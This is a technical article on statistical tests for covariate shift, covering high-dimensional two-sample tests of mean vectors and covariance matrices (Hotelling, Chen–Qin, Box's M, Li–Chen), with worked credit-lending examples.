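# Detecting covariate shift by comparing means and covariances in high-dimensional data

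## Covariate shift and the question of whether two samples differ

Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of a predictive model's inputs between training and use, while the way the outcome depends on the inputs stays the same. For example, a bank might fit a credit model on applicants from one region and then lend in another. The new applicants may earn less and owe more, but if people with a given income and debt default as often as before, the bank faces covariate shift. The training sample is the set of inputs used to fit the model, and the live sample is the set the model receives in use.

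Outcomes, or labels, for the live sample tend to come late. They arrive 30 to 180 days after the decision in fraud detection and 12 to 36 months after it in consumer credit, according to Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*. Until then, the inputs are nearly all there is to compare. A natural comparison uses the average of each input variable, or feature, and the covariances, which measure how widely the features spread and how they vary together. This is textbook statistics for a handful of features, but not for hundreds or thousands.

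### Covariate shift and its relatives

Write X for the input, Y for the outcome, P for the training population and Q for the live one. The joint distribution of input and outcome factors in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(Y | X) P(X) = P(X | Y) P(Y)

Each standard kind of shift changes one factor and holds the other fixed. The examples come from *Distribution Shift*, in the documentation for DataEval, a software library for checking data.

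- Covariate shift: P(X) ≠ Q(X), but P(Y | X) = Q(Y | X). A vehicle detector built on clear daytime images meets heavy fog.
- Label shift: P(Y) ≠ Q(Y), but P(X | Y) = Q(X | Y). Targets made up half of the training images and are rare in use.
- Concept shift, or concept drift: P(Y | X) ≠ Q(Y | X), but P(X) = Q(X). A new vehicle variant looks like one class and belongs to another.

Real changes often mix all of these, as DataEval also points out, so treating a change as one of the pure cases is an assumption. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) notes that nobody can meaningfully predict the live labels without some assumption about the shift. Covariate shift is an attractive one because it comes with a remedy. Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, proposed weighting each training example by the density ratio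 Q(x)/P(x), which is how many times more likely its input is in the live population than in the training population.

### Two-sample tests

A two-sample test assesses whether two samples could have come from the same distribution. The null hypothesis is that they did, so P(X) = Q(X). The analyst computes a statistic T that tends to be large when the distributions differ, such as the distance between the two sample means. The p-value is the probability of a T at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. The test raises an alarm when the p-value is at most a chosen level α, often 0.05.

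The size of such a procedure is the probability that it reports a change when there is none, and its power is the probability that it detects a real one. Power depends on the type of change, so a test can have power near 1 against a shift in the mean but no higher than α against a change in correlation.

A permutation test uses the data to estimate the distribution of T under the null hypothesis, which is needed to compute a p-value. If both samples come from the same population, the labels "training" and "live" are arbitrary. The analyst therefore pools the inputs, splits them at random into two groups of the original sizes, recomputes T, and repeats this B times. If b of the recomputed values are at least as large as the observed one, the p-value is (b + 1)/(B + 1). Suppose the training values are 1, 2, 3 and the live values are 7, 8, 9, so the means differ by 6. There are 20 ways to split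 six numbers into two groups of three, and only the actual split and the one that swaps the two groups give a difference that large, so the exact p-value is 2/20 = 0.10. With three inputs in each sample, this test cannot reject the null hypothesis at the 5% level, however far apart the samples are.

A permutation test keeps its size at or below α for any statistic T and any number of dimensions, provided the inputs are exchangeable under the null hypothesis. If the live sample comes from a single week and inputs within a week resemble each other, shuffling understates the ordinary variation between weeks, and false alarms become more frequent. The guarantee does not cover power, which depends on the choice of T.

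### What unlabelled inputs cannot show

If the relation of outcome to input changes but the distribution of the inputs does not, any statistic computed from the inputs alone has the same distribution as it would without the change. A test based on it therefore has power equal to its size, regardless of how much data is collected or which statistic is chosen.

In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) deliberately created this situation to test a label-free detector they had built for a family of pre-trained networks for tabular data. On ten datasets, they reassigned the class labels of the live batch but left its inputs alone, and accuracy fell by 52 to 98 percentage points. They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a changed batch gets a higher alarm score than an unchanged one, with 0.5 for guessing. On nine datasets, the AUROC stayed within 0.03 of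 its value under no change. It was 0.79 on Covertype, compared with 0.57 under no change, but there their sampling had also slightly disturbed the inputs.

Solozobov ran a similar check on 1.37 million loans from the lender Lending Club, altering outcomes but not features. The outputs of four label-free monitors changed by exactly zero. This is closer to an arithmetic consequence than an empirical finding, since the monitors' inputs had not changed, and Solozobov presents it as a structural verification.

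A test on unlabelled inputs can establish that P(X) changed, but not that the change was covariate shift, which also requires P(Y | X) to stay the same. Nguyen and colleagues also imposed label shift, and their detector scored between 0.92 and 1.00 on seven of the ten datasets, because changing the mix of classes usually changes the distribution of inputs. On two others, Bank Marketing and Diabetes Readmission, it scored only 0.57 and 0.58 even after a full change of mix, because the classes have such similar inputs.

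### Testing the covariate-shift assumption with labels

Testing that claim requires labelled inputs from both populations. An ordinary two-sample test on the pairs (X, Y) is unsuitable because, as Zhu and Zhao (2026) explain in *Testing Homogeneity of Conditional Distributions*, it may reject only because the inputs differ. The same objection applies to a procedure in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025), which tests for label shift first and, if it detects none, tests the joint distribution for concept drift. The second test could still detect a difference that comes from the inputs alone.

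*A Distribution-Free Test of Covariate Shift Using Conformal Prediction* (Hu and Lei, 2020) avoids this problem by reweighting. Its null hypothesis is that P(Y | X = x) = Q(Y | X = x) for almost every x. The labelled live sample may be much smaller than the training sample.

1. On one part of the data, train classifiers to tell training from live examples, and derive from them two estimates: the density ratio of the inputs, g(x) = Q(x)/P(x), and a score V(x, y) = P(y | x)/Q(y | x), which is high when an outcome fits the training relation better than the live one.
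2. For each of K held-out live examples, take a fresh batch of m training examples and compute the rank of the live example's score within the batch, each example counting in proportion to g. Scale the rank to U, between 0 and 1.
3. If the relation is unchanged, U is uniform with mean 1/2 and variance 1/12. If it has changed, live examples rank low on average. Raise an alarm when √(12K) · (1/2 − average U) exceeds the normal critical value.

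In one simulation with five features, Hu and Lei shifted the mean of four features by one unit and, in half of the runs, also raised the live outcome by 0.5. With 200 labelled live examples, batches of 50 and logistic regression as the classifier, the test raised an alarm in 5.4% of repetitions when only the inputs had shifted and in 75% when the relation between inputs and outcome had also changed. With 500 examples, the power was 97.8%. The test is most vulnerable to errors in the estimate of g. When a random forest estimated g, the false alarm rate rose with more data, from 21.5% at 200 examples to 100% at 5,000.

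On real data, the choice of classifier can change the test's result. Hu and Lei split 1,503 noise measurements of aircraft wing sections by air speed. Logistic regression gave p-values of 0.003 or less, while a neural network gave values between 0.29 and 0.50. They trust the network, which told the two groups apart with far fewer errors. That seems reasonable, but the test does not include a rule for making this choice. In *De-biased Two-Sample U-Statistics With Application To Conditional Distribution Testing*, Chen and Lei (2024) later corrected the statistic so that errors in g affect it only at second order.

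*Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) gives a simpler check, which compares the model's errors on a small labelled live sample with its reweighted errors on held-out training data. If the check detects a difference, either the covariate shift assumption or the weights are wrong, but it can't show which. Finding no difference doesn't validate either one, because outcomes can change without changing the absolute errors.

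### Mean vectors and covariance matrices

Return to the bank, and suppose its model uses two features, income and debt, in thousands. In the training population the average income is 50 and the average debt 20. The mean vector is the list of these averages, (50, 20). Incomes have a standard deviation of 10 and debts of 5, and the correlation between them is 0.6, so that people who earn more also tend to owe more. The covariance matrix holds the variances on its diagonal and the covariance, 0.6 × 10 × 5 = 30, off it:

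| | Income | Debt |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 100 | 30 |
| Debt | 30 | 25 |

The mean vector and the covariance matrix are the first two moments of a distribution. Given a sample x₁, …, xₙ, the average x̄ estimates the mean, and the matrix S = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(xᵢ − x̄)ᵀ/(n − 1) estimates the covariance.

Now suppose the live population has the same averages and variances, but a correlation of −0.6. The two entries of 30 become −30, and nothing else changes. This is a serious change for a lender. If the two features are jointly Gaussian, the share of applicants with an income below 40 and a debt above 25 rises from about 0.2% to about 7%.

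### One test per feature

The simplest monitor, which runs a separate two-sample test on every feature, would miss it. The test is usually the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which DataEval describes as the standard baseline. For one feature, let F(x) be the fraction of training inputs at or below the value x, and G(x) the same fraction for live inputs. The statistic is the largest gap between the two curves, max |F(x) − G(x)|. It responds to changes in location, spread or shape, and is more sensitive in the middle of the distribution than in the tails.

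Testing more features raises the chance of a false alarm. With 20 independent features each tested at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. The Bonferroni correction runs each of p tests at level α/p instead, so the chance of any false alarm is at most p × α/p = α, however the features depend on one another.

The correction makes shifts harder to detect, especially those spread over many features. With 500 features, each test runs at level 0.0001, and a difference in means has to reach 3.9 standard errors instead of 2. If each sample has 200 inputs, one standard error is a tenth of a feature's standard deviation. The tests can still detect a sparse shift, meaning a larger change in a few features. For example, if one feature moves by half a standard deviation, a test of means detects it about 87% of the time. But the tests usually miss a dense shift, which is a small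 change spread over many features. If all 500 features are independent and each moves by a twentieth of a standard deviation, the monitor raises an alarm about one time in six, although the mean vector has moved more than twice as far as in the sparse example.

The monitor's power to detect a change in correlation alone is no greater than its size. In the bank's example, incomes and debts each have the same distribution as before, so the null hypothesis of each separate test is true. DataEval gives the example of a sensor whose noise was independent across channels and becomes correlated. A test has to consider features together to detect such a change, and the most obvious thing to compare is the covariance matrix.

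### Statistical significance and the size of a shift

A small p-value is evidence that a difference exists, but it is a poor measure of how large the difference is because it also depends on the amount of data. For one feature and two samples of n inputs each, the usual test statistic is the difference in means, measured in standard deviations, multiplied by √(n/2). A difference of 0.01 with a million inputs per sample gives a statistic of 7.07 and a p-value near 10⁻¹². A difference twenty times as large, 0.2, with a hundred inputs per sample gives 1.41 and a p-value of 0.16, which is not significant at the usual 5% level.

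This happens in deployed systems. Eck, Kabakci-Zorlu and colleagues (2022), in *A monitoring framework for deployed machine learning models with supply chain examples*, followed models on three real datasets and found statistically significant drift in features and predictions while the models' performance stayed stable. One response is to report a distance along with the p-value, which was a design aim of *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor* (2021). Another is to make the test less sensitive. When computing the standard error, one of DataEval's detectors treats a live batch of more than 75 inputs as if it had 75, so an alarm requires a shift of roughly 0.2 standard deviations.

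Even a large covariate shift does not necessarily reduce a model's accuracy. In the benchmark of Nguyen and colleagues, the shift in the census dataset Adult Income raised accuracy by 9.4 points. A detector based on maximum mean discrepancy, a distance computed from pairwise similarities between inputs, correctly flagged the change in the inputs almost every time. Whether accuracy falls depends on where the inputs moved and how well the model predicts there.

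### What "high-dimensional" means

Here, data are high-dimensional when the number of features p is comparable to or larger than the sample size n. A dataset with 500 features is therefore high-dimensional if it contains 200 inputs, but not if it contains a million.

As the number of features p grows relative to the sample size n, the covariance estimate is the first to become unreliable. A covariance matrix has p(p + 1)/2 distinct entries, which is 125,250 for 500 features, while a sample of 200 inputs contains only 100,000 numbers. The estimate S then has rank at most 199, so it shows no variance along some combinations of features even though the population varies along all of them. S is inaccurate well before p reaches n. With 100 independent features of variance 1 and 200 inputs, the variance that S assigns to different directions ranges from about 0.09 to about 2.9, although the true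 variance is 1 in every direction. Hotelling's test, the classical comparison of two mean vectors, inverts an estimate of this kind, so it loses power as p approaches the combined sample size and can't be computed beyond it.

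## What theory shows about comparing means

### Hotelling's test

Hotelling's test, which the statistician Harold Hotelling proposed in 1931, measures the gap between two sample means relative to the spread of the data in the direction of the gap. Let the training sample have n₁ inputs and mean x̄₁, and the live sample n₂ inputs and mean x̄₂. Let S be the pooled covariance matrix, a weighted average of the two sample covariance matrices. The statistic is

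T² = h (x̄₁ − x̄₂)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x̄₁ − x̄₂), where h = n₁n₂/(n₁ + n₂)

Without the factor h, this is the squared Mahalanobis distance between the sample means. Suppose the bank's average income and average debt both rise by half a standard deviation, to 55 and 22.5. With the true covariance matrix, the squared distance is 0.31. If income rises by the same amount but debt falls to 17.5, it is 1.25. The squared distance is four times as large in the second case because people who earn more usually owe more, so a shift like this seldom arises by chance.

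For Gaussian data with a common covariance matrix, T² follows a rescaled F distribution, so the size of the test is exact. Hu and Bai (2015), in *A review of 20 years of naive tests of significance*, add that the T² test is the most powerful of the tests whose results are unchanged by any invertible linear transformation of the features, such as a change of units.

### Why many features weaken it

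S⁻¹ is the weak point. The ratio of features to degrees of freedom in S is y = p/(n₁ + n₂ − 2).

1. T² is a sum over p perpendicular directions. In each one, it divides the squared gap between the means by the variance that S assigns to that direction.
2. Unless p is small relative to the sample size, these variances are too spread out, as described earlier. If the true variance is 1 in every direction, the ratio of the largest to the smallest estimate approaches (1 + √y)²/(1 − √y)². As Bai and Saranadasa (1996), in *Effect of High Dimension*, calculate, this is 1.5 at y = 0.01, 3.7 at y = 0.1 and about 3,000 at y = 0.93.
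3. Dividing by a variance that is far too small inflates whatever noise lies in that direction. A few such directions then dominate T², which fluctuates more when nothing has changed, so the test needs a higher cut-off.
4. Once p exceeds n₁ + n₂ − 2, some of the estimated variances are zero, so T² is undefined.

Bai and Saranadasa also derived how much power this costs. Let D² be the squared Mahalanobis distance between the population means, Φ the standard normal distribution function and z the normal cut-off, 1.645 at the 5% level. For Gaussian data and small shifts, the power is approximately

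Φ(−z + √(1 − y) · hD²/√(2p))

Estimating the covariance matrix introduces the factor √(1 − y), which lowers the test's power. The table applies the formula to 200 training and 200 live inputs, with independent features of variance 1 and squared mean differences that add up to 0.3. The last column leaves the factor out.

| Features | Power of Hotelling's test | Power without the factor √(1 − y) |
|---|---|---|
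| 40 | 94% | 96% |
| 200 | 28% | 44% |
| 380 | 8% | 29% |
| 600 | undefined | 22% |

Both columns fall because more features add noise while the total shift stays the same. With 380 features, though, Hotelling's test is barely better than an alarm that goes off at random 5% of the time.

### Leaving out the inverse, and the bias of raw distances

Bai and Saranadasa proposed to drop S⁻¹ and use the ordinary squared distance ‖x̄₁ − x̄₂‖², the sum of the squared differences over all features. This distance exists for any p, but it is biased. Let μ₁ and μ₂ be the population means, Σ₁ and Σ₂ the population covariance matrices, and tr the trace, which is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The average value of the raw distance is

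‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + tr(Σ₁)/n₁ + tr(Σ₂)/n₂

With 1,000 independent features of variance 1 and 200 inputs in each sample, the raw squared distance between the sample means averages 1,000/200 + 1,000/200 = 10 when there is no shift. A true squared shift of 1 raises the average only to 11. The bias also depends on the sample sizes. If a later live batch has 50 inputs instead of 200, the average without any shift is 25, so a monitor with a fixed alarm threshold would go off because the batch was small.

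Bai and Saranadasa therefore subtract an estimate of the bias, (1/n₁ + 1/n₂) tr(S), and divide the result by an estimate of its standard deviation. Their theory assumes that the two covariance matrices are equal, that p grows no faster than in proportion to the sample size, and that no single direction dominates the variance. It does not require Gaussian data. With a common covariance matrix Σ, the power is approximately

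Φ(−z + h‖μ₁ − μ₂‖²/√(2 tr(Σ²)))

For independent features with variance 1, tr(Σ²) = p, which gives the last column of the table.

However, the test ignores correlation when it measures the gap, so the bank's two shifts, with debt rising or falling, have the same ordinary squared distance of 31.25. Bai and Saranadasa claim an advantage over Hotelling's test only when the covariance structure is reasonably regular, and Hotelling's test can be much better when there are few features and strong correlations. The distance also depends on units. Recording income in dollars instead of thousands of dollars multiplies its contribution by a million. Srivastava and Du addressed this in 2008 by dividing each squared difference by the feature's estimated variance. Feng, Zou and colleagues (2015), in *Two-Sample Behrens-Fisher Problem for High-Dimensional Data*, developed a test of this kind for samples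 with unequal covariances.

### Chen and Qin's statistic

The bias comes from multiplying each input by itself. For two different training inputs, the average of XᵢᵀXⱼ is ‖μ₁‖², but the average of XᵢᵀXᵢ is ‖μ₁‖² + tr(Σ₁). Chen and Qin (2010), in *A Two-Sample Test for High-Dimensional Data with Applications to Gene-Set Testing*, leave those products out. Their statistic, with X for training inputs and Z for live ones, is

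T = Σ_{i≠j} XᵢᵀXⱼ/(n₁(n₁ − 1)) + Σ_{i≠j} ZᵢᵀZⱼ/(n₂(n₂ − 1)) − 2 Σ_{i,j} XᵢᵀZⱼ/(n₁n₂)

Its average is exactly ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖². Algebraically, T equals the raw squared distance minus tr(S₁)/n₁ and tr(S₂)/n₂, so it corrects for each sample's own variance and does not need equal covariances. When the means are equal, its variance is

2 tr(Σ₁²)/(n₁(n₁ − 1)) + 2 tr(Σ₂²)/(n₂(n₂ − 1)) + 4 tr(Σ₁Σ₂)/(n₁n₂)

The test estimates this variance, divides T by its square root and raises an alarm when the result exceeds z. In the example with 1,000 features, the standard deviation of T is 0.45, so the 5% cut-off is 0.74. A squared shift of 1 raises the average of T from 0 to 1, which gives a power of about 0.72. The general formula replaces Σ in Bai and Saranadasa's expression with a weighted average, (n₂Σ₁ + n₁Σ₂)/(n₁ + n₂), which gives more weight to the covariance of the smaller sample.

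Chen and Qin place no direct limit on p relative to n. Their main condition is that, when Σ₁ = Σ₂ = Σ, the ratio tr(Σ⁴)/tr(Σ²)² approaches zero, which means that the variance must not be concentrated in a few directions. They also assume that the two sample sizes grow in proportion and that the inputs are linear combinations of variables that behave almost as if they were independent. The power formula applies to small shifts.

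They applied the test to gene expression in 37 leukaemia patients of one molecular type and 42 of another, with sets of up to 2,112 genes. To check the test's false-positive rate, they randomly split the group of 42 in half and compared the halves. The p-values were close to uniform, as they should be when the groups don't differ. A monitoring team can run the same check by repeatedly splitting its training sample.

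### Dense and sparse shifts

For independent features with equal variances, the power of Chen and Qin's test depends only on the total squared shift, while the power of testing each feature with a Bonferroni correction also depends on how that total is spread across features. The next table compares the two tests in the same example, with shifts measured in standard deviations and the total squared shift fixed at 1.

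| Features that shift | Shift in each | Chen and Qin's test | Per-feature tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.032 | 0.72 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.72 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.72 | nearly 1 |

The standard error of each difference in means is 0.1. The densest shift therefore moves each feature by about a third of a standard error, while the Bonferroni correction requires a difference of 4.1 standard errors to raise an alarm. The sparsest shift moves one feature by ten standard errors. A per-feature test easily detects this shift and shows which feature moved, whereas Chen and Qin's test cannot identify the feature.

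Chen and Qin's statistic is sum-type. A maximum-type statistic uses only the largest standardized difference, and for independent features its cut-off is almost the same as Bonferroni's. Cai, Liu and Xia published an influential version in 2014, which Hu and Bai review. It multiplies the vector of differences by an estimate of Σ⁻¹ before taking the maximum, which can strengthen a sparse signal. For example, if only one of two features shifts and their correlation is 0.6, the unshifted feature helps predict the noise in the shifted one, and the standardized shift grows by 25%. The method needs a good estimate of Σ⁻¹. With many features, getting one requires assumptions, such as that most entries of Σ⁻¹ are zero or close to zero.

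Thresholding is a compromise between the sum and the maximum. Let zₖ be the difference in means for feature k, divided by its standard error. After standardization, Chen and Qin's statistic is roughly the sum of zₖ² − 1 over all features. When only ten of the 1,000 features shift, the other 990 add only noise. *Two-Sample Tests for High Dimensional Means with Thresholding and Data Transformation* (Chen, Li and Zhong, 2014) proposes keeping only the features for which zₖ² exceeds 2s log p, with s between 0 and 1. For 1,000 features and s = 0.5, the means must differ by at least 2.6 standard errors. In the ten-feature row of the table, this keeps about 90% of the signal and halves the noise, so the signal-to-noise ratio rises from 2.2 to 3.9.

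The best threshold depends on the size and number of the shifts, which the analyst doesn't know. Chen and colleagues therefore compute the standardized statistic at many thresholds, take the largest value and use a cut-off that accounts for this search. They assume that features far apart in some ordering are nearly independent. This is natural for genes along a chromosome or readings over time, but less so for the columns in a table of loan applications.

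For sparse shifts in uncorrelated Gaussian features, Ingster showed in 1997 that below a certain shift size, no test can make both its false alarm rate and its miss rate approach zero as p grows. With ten shifted features out of 1,000, this threshold is about 1.5 standard errors per feature, well below the 4.1 that a single feature needs to pass the Bonferroni cut-off. The result is asymptotic, so it is only a rough guide for 1,000 features.

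An analyst who does not know whether to expect a dense or a sparse shift can run both kinds of test. *Asymptotic Independence of the Sum and Maximum of Dependent Random Variables* (2022) shows that the two statistics become independent as p grows, so their p-values are easy to combine into a test of the correct size. Running each test at about 2.5% lowers the power of the sum-type test in the example from 0.72 to about 0.61. That loss seems reasonable, given that the maximum-type test alone would have power of 0.09 against the densest shift.

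### When a few directions dominate

Features in real data often share common causes. If every pair of the 1,000 features had a correlation of 0.5, one direction would account for half of the total variance, and tr(Σ⁴)/tr(Σ²)² would be nearly 1 instead of 0.001. The standard deviation of Chen and Qin's statistic T would rise from 0.45 to 7.1, making a squared shift of 1 very hard to detect. The normal cut-off would also be wrong, because T would behave like a single squared normal variable, which has a much longer right tail. A nominal 5% test would raise a false alarm 6.8% of the time. At a nominal 0.1%, which a team might choose for a monitor that runs every hour, the false alarm rate would be about 2%, or twenty times too high.

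*An approximate randomization test* (Wang and Xu, 2021) derives every limiting distribution that T can have when the means are equal. Each is the distribution of a weighted sum of a normal variable and centred squared normal variables, with weights that depend on the eigenvalues of the covariance matrices. Estimating all the weights is hard when p is large.

The bootstrap, which resamples the observed inputs with replacement, is no solution. It treats the sample covariance matrices as if they were the true ones, and their eigenvalues are too spread out. In the example with independent features, it overestimates the variance of T by a factor of about 3.5, which would cut the power from 0.72 to about 0.2. Wang and Xu instead proceed as follows:

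1. Pair up the inputs within each sample and take half the difference of each pair. The population mean cancels out.
2. Give each half-difference a random sign and compute Chen and Qin's statistic from the results.
3. Repeat with new signs, and use the values as the distribution of T under equal means.

The procedure's false alarm rate provably approaches the intended level as both samples grow, for any covariance matrices, equal or not. One sample can be much larger than the other, as is usual when comparing a small live batch with a large training set. The procedure corrects the false alarm rate but can't recover the power lost to the correlation.

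### Permutation p-values when covariances differ

A permutation test keeps its size when the two distributions are identical. Even with a mean statistic, its null hypothesis is that the entire distributions are equal, so a small p-value does not necessarily show that the means differ. Comparing means without assuming equal covariances is known as the Behrens–Fisher problem, and shuffling the data does not solve it.

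For a single feature with variances σ₁² and σ₂² and sample sizes n₁ and n₂, the difference between the sample means has variance σ₁²/n₁ + σ₂²/n₂. *Randomization Inference* (Ritzwoller, Romano and Shaikh, 2024) explains that when a permutation test shuffles the two samples together, the variance of the difference becomes about σ₁²/n₂ + σ₂²/n₁, with the sample sizes swapped. The two variances agree when the sample sizes are equal, but they can differ widely when they are not. If there are 10,000 training inputs and 200 live ones, and the live population has the same mean but twice the standard deviation, the true variance is 0.0201 and the shuffled one is 0.0054, so a 5% permutation test rejects 31% of the time. If the live standard deviation is half as large as the training one, the test almost never rejects, and it also misses real shifts in the mean.

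With many features, the raw squared distance is far more sensitive to this problem because its bias depends on the variances too. Suppose there are 1,000 independent features, the sample sizes are the same as before, the means are again equal, and the live variances are 10% higher. The raw distance then averages 5.6, while its shuffled values average 5.1 with a standard deviation of 0.23. A permutation test at the 5% level rejects about 68% of the time, compared with about 7% if it uses Chen and Qin's statistic instead.

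A change in variance is also a change in P(X), so the 68% are not false alarms for a team that wants to know about any change in the inputs. But the team would look for a shift in the means that isn't there, and a joint test of means and covariances checks for both kinds of change more directly.

Two related changes adapt the permutation test to questions about means alone. *Exact and asymptotically robust permutation tests* (2013) divides the difference in means by its estimated standard error, √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂), where s₁² and s₂² are the sample variances, and recomputes both the difference and the standard error in every shuffle. *Prepivoted permutation tests* (2021) first converts the statistic into a large-sample p-value, then uses one minus that p-value as the statistic in the permutation test. With either change, the test remains exact when the distributions are identical and has approximately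 the right size in large samples when only the means are equal. For sum-type statistics with many features, Wang and Xu's random signs serve the same purpose but do not give an exact test.

### Recent refinements

Many later tests use some of the information about correlation that Bai and Saranadasa discarded. Ridge regularization replaces S⁻¹ with (S + λI)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix. The result is close to Hotelling's test when λ is small and to the ordinary squared distance when λ is large. Random projection maps the inputs at random to fewer dimensions and applies Hotelling's test there. The result depends on which projection is drawn, so *Random Projection Tests via Cauchy Combination for Two-Sample Mean* (2026) combines the p-values from several projections.

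Hu, Tong and Genton (2020), in *A Pairwise Hotelling Method for Testing High-Dimensional Mean Vectors*, object that ridge and projection methods try to account for every correlation, even though most may be close to zero and impossible to estimate well from a small sample. Their test first looks for strongly correlated pairs of features. It then adds up a two-feature Hotelling statistic for each pair and an ordinary squared t statistic for each feature that isn't strongly correlated with any other. In the bank's data, income and debt would form a pair, so the test would again distinguish between debt rising and debt falling. The theory requires each feature to be strongly correlated with only a few others, which excludes data in which a common factor affects all the features.

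A few outliers can dominate the sum-type statistics, because these use products of the inputs. *High-Dimensional Two-Sample Test for Elliptical Symmetry Distribution* (2026) describes a large literature on replacing the raw values with ranks or spatial signs. The spatial sign of an input is the vector from the centre of the data to that input, scaled to length 1, so an outlier counts no more than any other input.

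All of these tests will flag a trivial shift if there is enough data. *Testing the Deviation of a High-dimensional Mean* (2026) compares the gap between the two mean vectors with a positive constant d₀ instead of with zero. This is closer to the practical question in monitoring, but choosing d₀ requires knowing how large a shift the model can tolerate.

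## What theory shows about comparing covariances, alone or with means

### Box's M and the likelihood-ratio test

In the bank's example, the correlation between income and debt changes from 0.6 to −0.6 while both averages stay the same, so a comparison of means has nothing to detect. The classical way to compare covariance matrices is Box's M, which the statistician George Box proposed in 1949. It is a likelihood-ratio test, based on how much better Gaussian distributions fit the data when each sample has its own covariance matrix than when the two share one. Let S₁ and S₂ be the sample covariance matrices, S the pooled one, and |S| the determinant of S. Then

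M = (n₁ + n₂ − 2) log|S| − (n₁ − 1) log|S₁| − (n₂ − 1) log|S₂|

The bank's two population matrices both have determinant 1,600. Their average has determinant 2,500, because the opposite correlations cancel. If each sample has 200 inputs and matches its population exactly, M is about 178. For Gaussian data without a shift, M approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with p(p + 1)/2 degrees of freedom. Two features give 3 degrees of freedom and a 5% cut-off of 7.8.

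M depends on ratios of variances, so doubling the variance counts as much in a direction with little variance as in one with a lot. *Visualizing Tests for Equality of Covariance Matrices* (Friendly and Sigal, 2018) illustrates this with four measurements on three species of iris. Two directions hold 98% of the total variance, but the species' covariances differ more clearly in the other two, which contribute to the test's rejection of equal covariances.

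The chi-squared cut-off is wrong for non-Gaussian data, and a larger sample doesn't fix it. The variance of a sample variance is about σ⁴(κ − 1)/n, where the kurtosis κ is the average fourth power of the standardized feature. κ is 3 for a Gaussian feature and 9 for a t distribution with five degrees of freedom, a common model of heavy tails. For a single feature with this t distribution, the variance of the sample variance is therefore four times what it would be for a Gaussian feature, and a nominal 5% test raises a false alarm about 33% of the time in large samples. Friendly and Sigal cite simulations in which even modest departures from normality had this kind of effect.

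### Many features and the corrected likelihood ratio

Box's M also fails for Gaussian data when there are many features. The logarithm of a determinant is the sum of the logarithms of the eigenvalues, which are the variances along p perpendicular directions. Estimated eigenvalues are too spread out, and on a log scale the small ones lower the sum more than the large ones raise it, so log|S₁| and log|S₂| are too low. The pooled matrix has a smaller bias because it uses more data, and this difference in bias makes M larger even when the populations are identical.

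With 200 inputs in each sample and 40 features, the chi-squared cut-off gives a false alarm about 70% of the time. Box proposed multiplying M by a correction factor, which solves the problem at 40 features. At 100 features the corrected test still gives a false alarm about a quarter of the time, and at 150 it almost always does.

Once p reaches the size of either sample, a determinant is zero and M is undefined. *Homogeneity Test of Several High-Dimensional Covariance Matrices for Stationary Processes under Non-normality* (2020) replaces each determinant with the sum of all entries of the matrix, which can always be computed. This sum is the variance of the total of all features, so the modified test misses any change that does not affect that variance.

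In *Corrections to LRT on Large Dimensional Covariance Matrix by RMT*, Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2009) keep the likelihood ratio statistic but replace its cut-off. The statistic depends on the data only through the eigenvalues of S₁S₂⁻¹, which compare the two estimated variances in each of p directions. Random matrix theory, the study of the eigenvalues of large random matrices, gives the statistic's mean and variance when p grows in proportion to the sample sizes. After standardization, the statistic is approximately normal. In a simulation with 40 features and samples of 800 and 400, the new cut-off reduced the false alarm rate from 21% to 5.6%.

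The corrected test requires finite fourth moments but not Gaussian data, because the formulas include the kurtosis. It also requires p to be smaller than both sample sizes. As p approaches the smaller sample size, the variance of the statistic grows without limit and the test loses power.

### An unbiased estimate of the squared distance

These likelihood-ratio tests are unavailable in the earlier example, which has 1,000 independent features of variance 1 and 200 inputs in each sample. The squared Frobenius distance, tr((Σ₁ − Σ₂)²), compares covariances without an inverse or determinant. It is the sum of the squared differences between corresponding entries of the two population matrices.

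The raw distance, which replaces Σ₁ and Σ₂ with the sample matrices, has a huge bias. Each matrix has a million entries, and the difference between corresponding sample entries has a variance of about 0.01, so the raw distance averages about 10,000 with no shift. If every variance rises by 10%, the true squared distance is only 10. The bias also depends on batch size, as it does for means, and with 50 live inputs the raw distance averages about 25,000.

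Li and Chen (2012), in *Two Sample Tests for High-Dimensional Covariance Matrices*, remove the bias in the way that Chen and Qin do for means, by leaving out products of an input with itself. They start from

tr((Σ₁ − Σ₂)²) = tr(Σ₁²) + tr(Σ₂²) − 2 tr(Σ₁Σ₂)

If the means are zero, (XᵢᵀXⱼ)² averages exactly tr(Σ₁²) for two different training inputs, and (XᵢᵀZⱼ)² averages tr(Σ₁Σ₂) for a training input and a live one. The estimate is therefore

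V = Σ_{i≠j} (XᵢᵀXⱼ)²/(n₁(n₁ − 1)) + Σ_{i≠j} (ZᵢᵀZⱼ)²/(n₂(n₂ − 1)) − 2 Σ_{i,j} (XᵢᵀZⱼ)²/(n₁n₂)

For unknown means, Li and Chen add correction terms that run over sets of three and four different inputs. Because these are slow to compute directly, they also suggest subtracting the sample mean from every input and using V unchanged, which introduces some bias. The bias can be large, because subtracting the mean makes the inputs within a sample slightly dependent, which adds about (tr(Σ₁)/n₁)² + (tr(Σ₂)/n₂)² to the average of V. In the example this is 50, enough to make a nominal 5% test raise a false alarm about 80% of the time. Computing the full correction is better, and matrix algebra can do it in a similar amount of time from the table of all products XᵢᵀXⱼ, ZᵢᵀZⱼ and XᵢᵀZⱼ.

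When Σ₁ = Σ₂ = Σ, the variance of the full estimate is approximately

4 (1/n₁ + 1/n₂)² tr(Σ²)²

In the example, the standard deviation is 20 and the 5% cut-off is 33. If every variance rises by 18%, the squared distance is 1,000 × 0.18² ≈ 32, so the test detects the change about half the time. However, the test estimates the standard deviation from both samples, so the live sample's larger variances also raise the cut-off. The same detection rate therefore requires a rise of about 20%.

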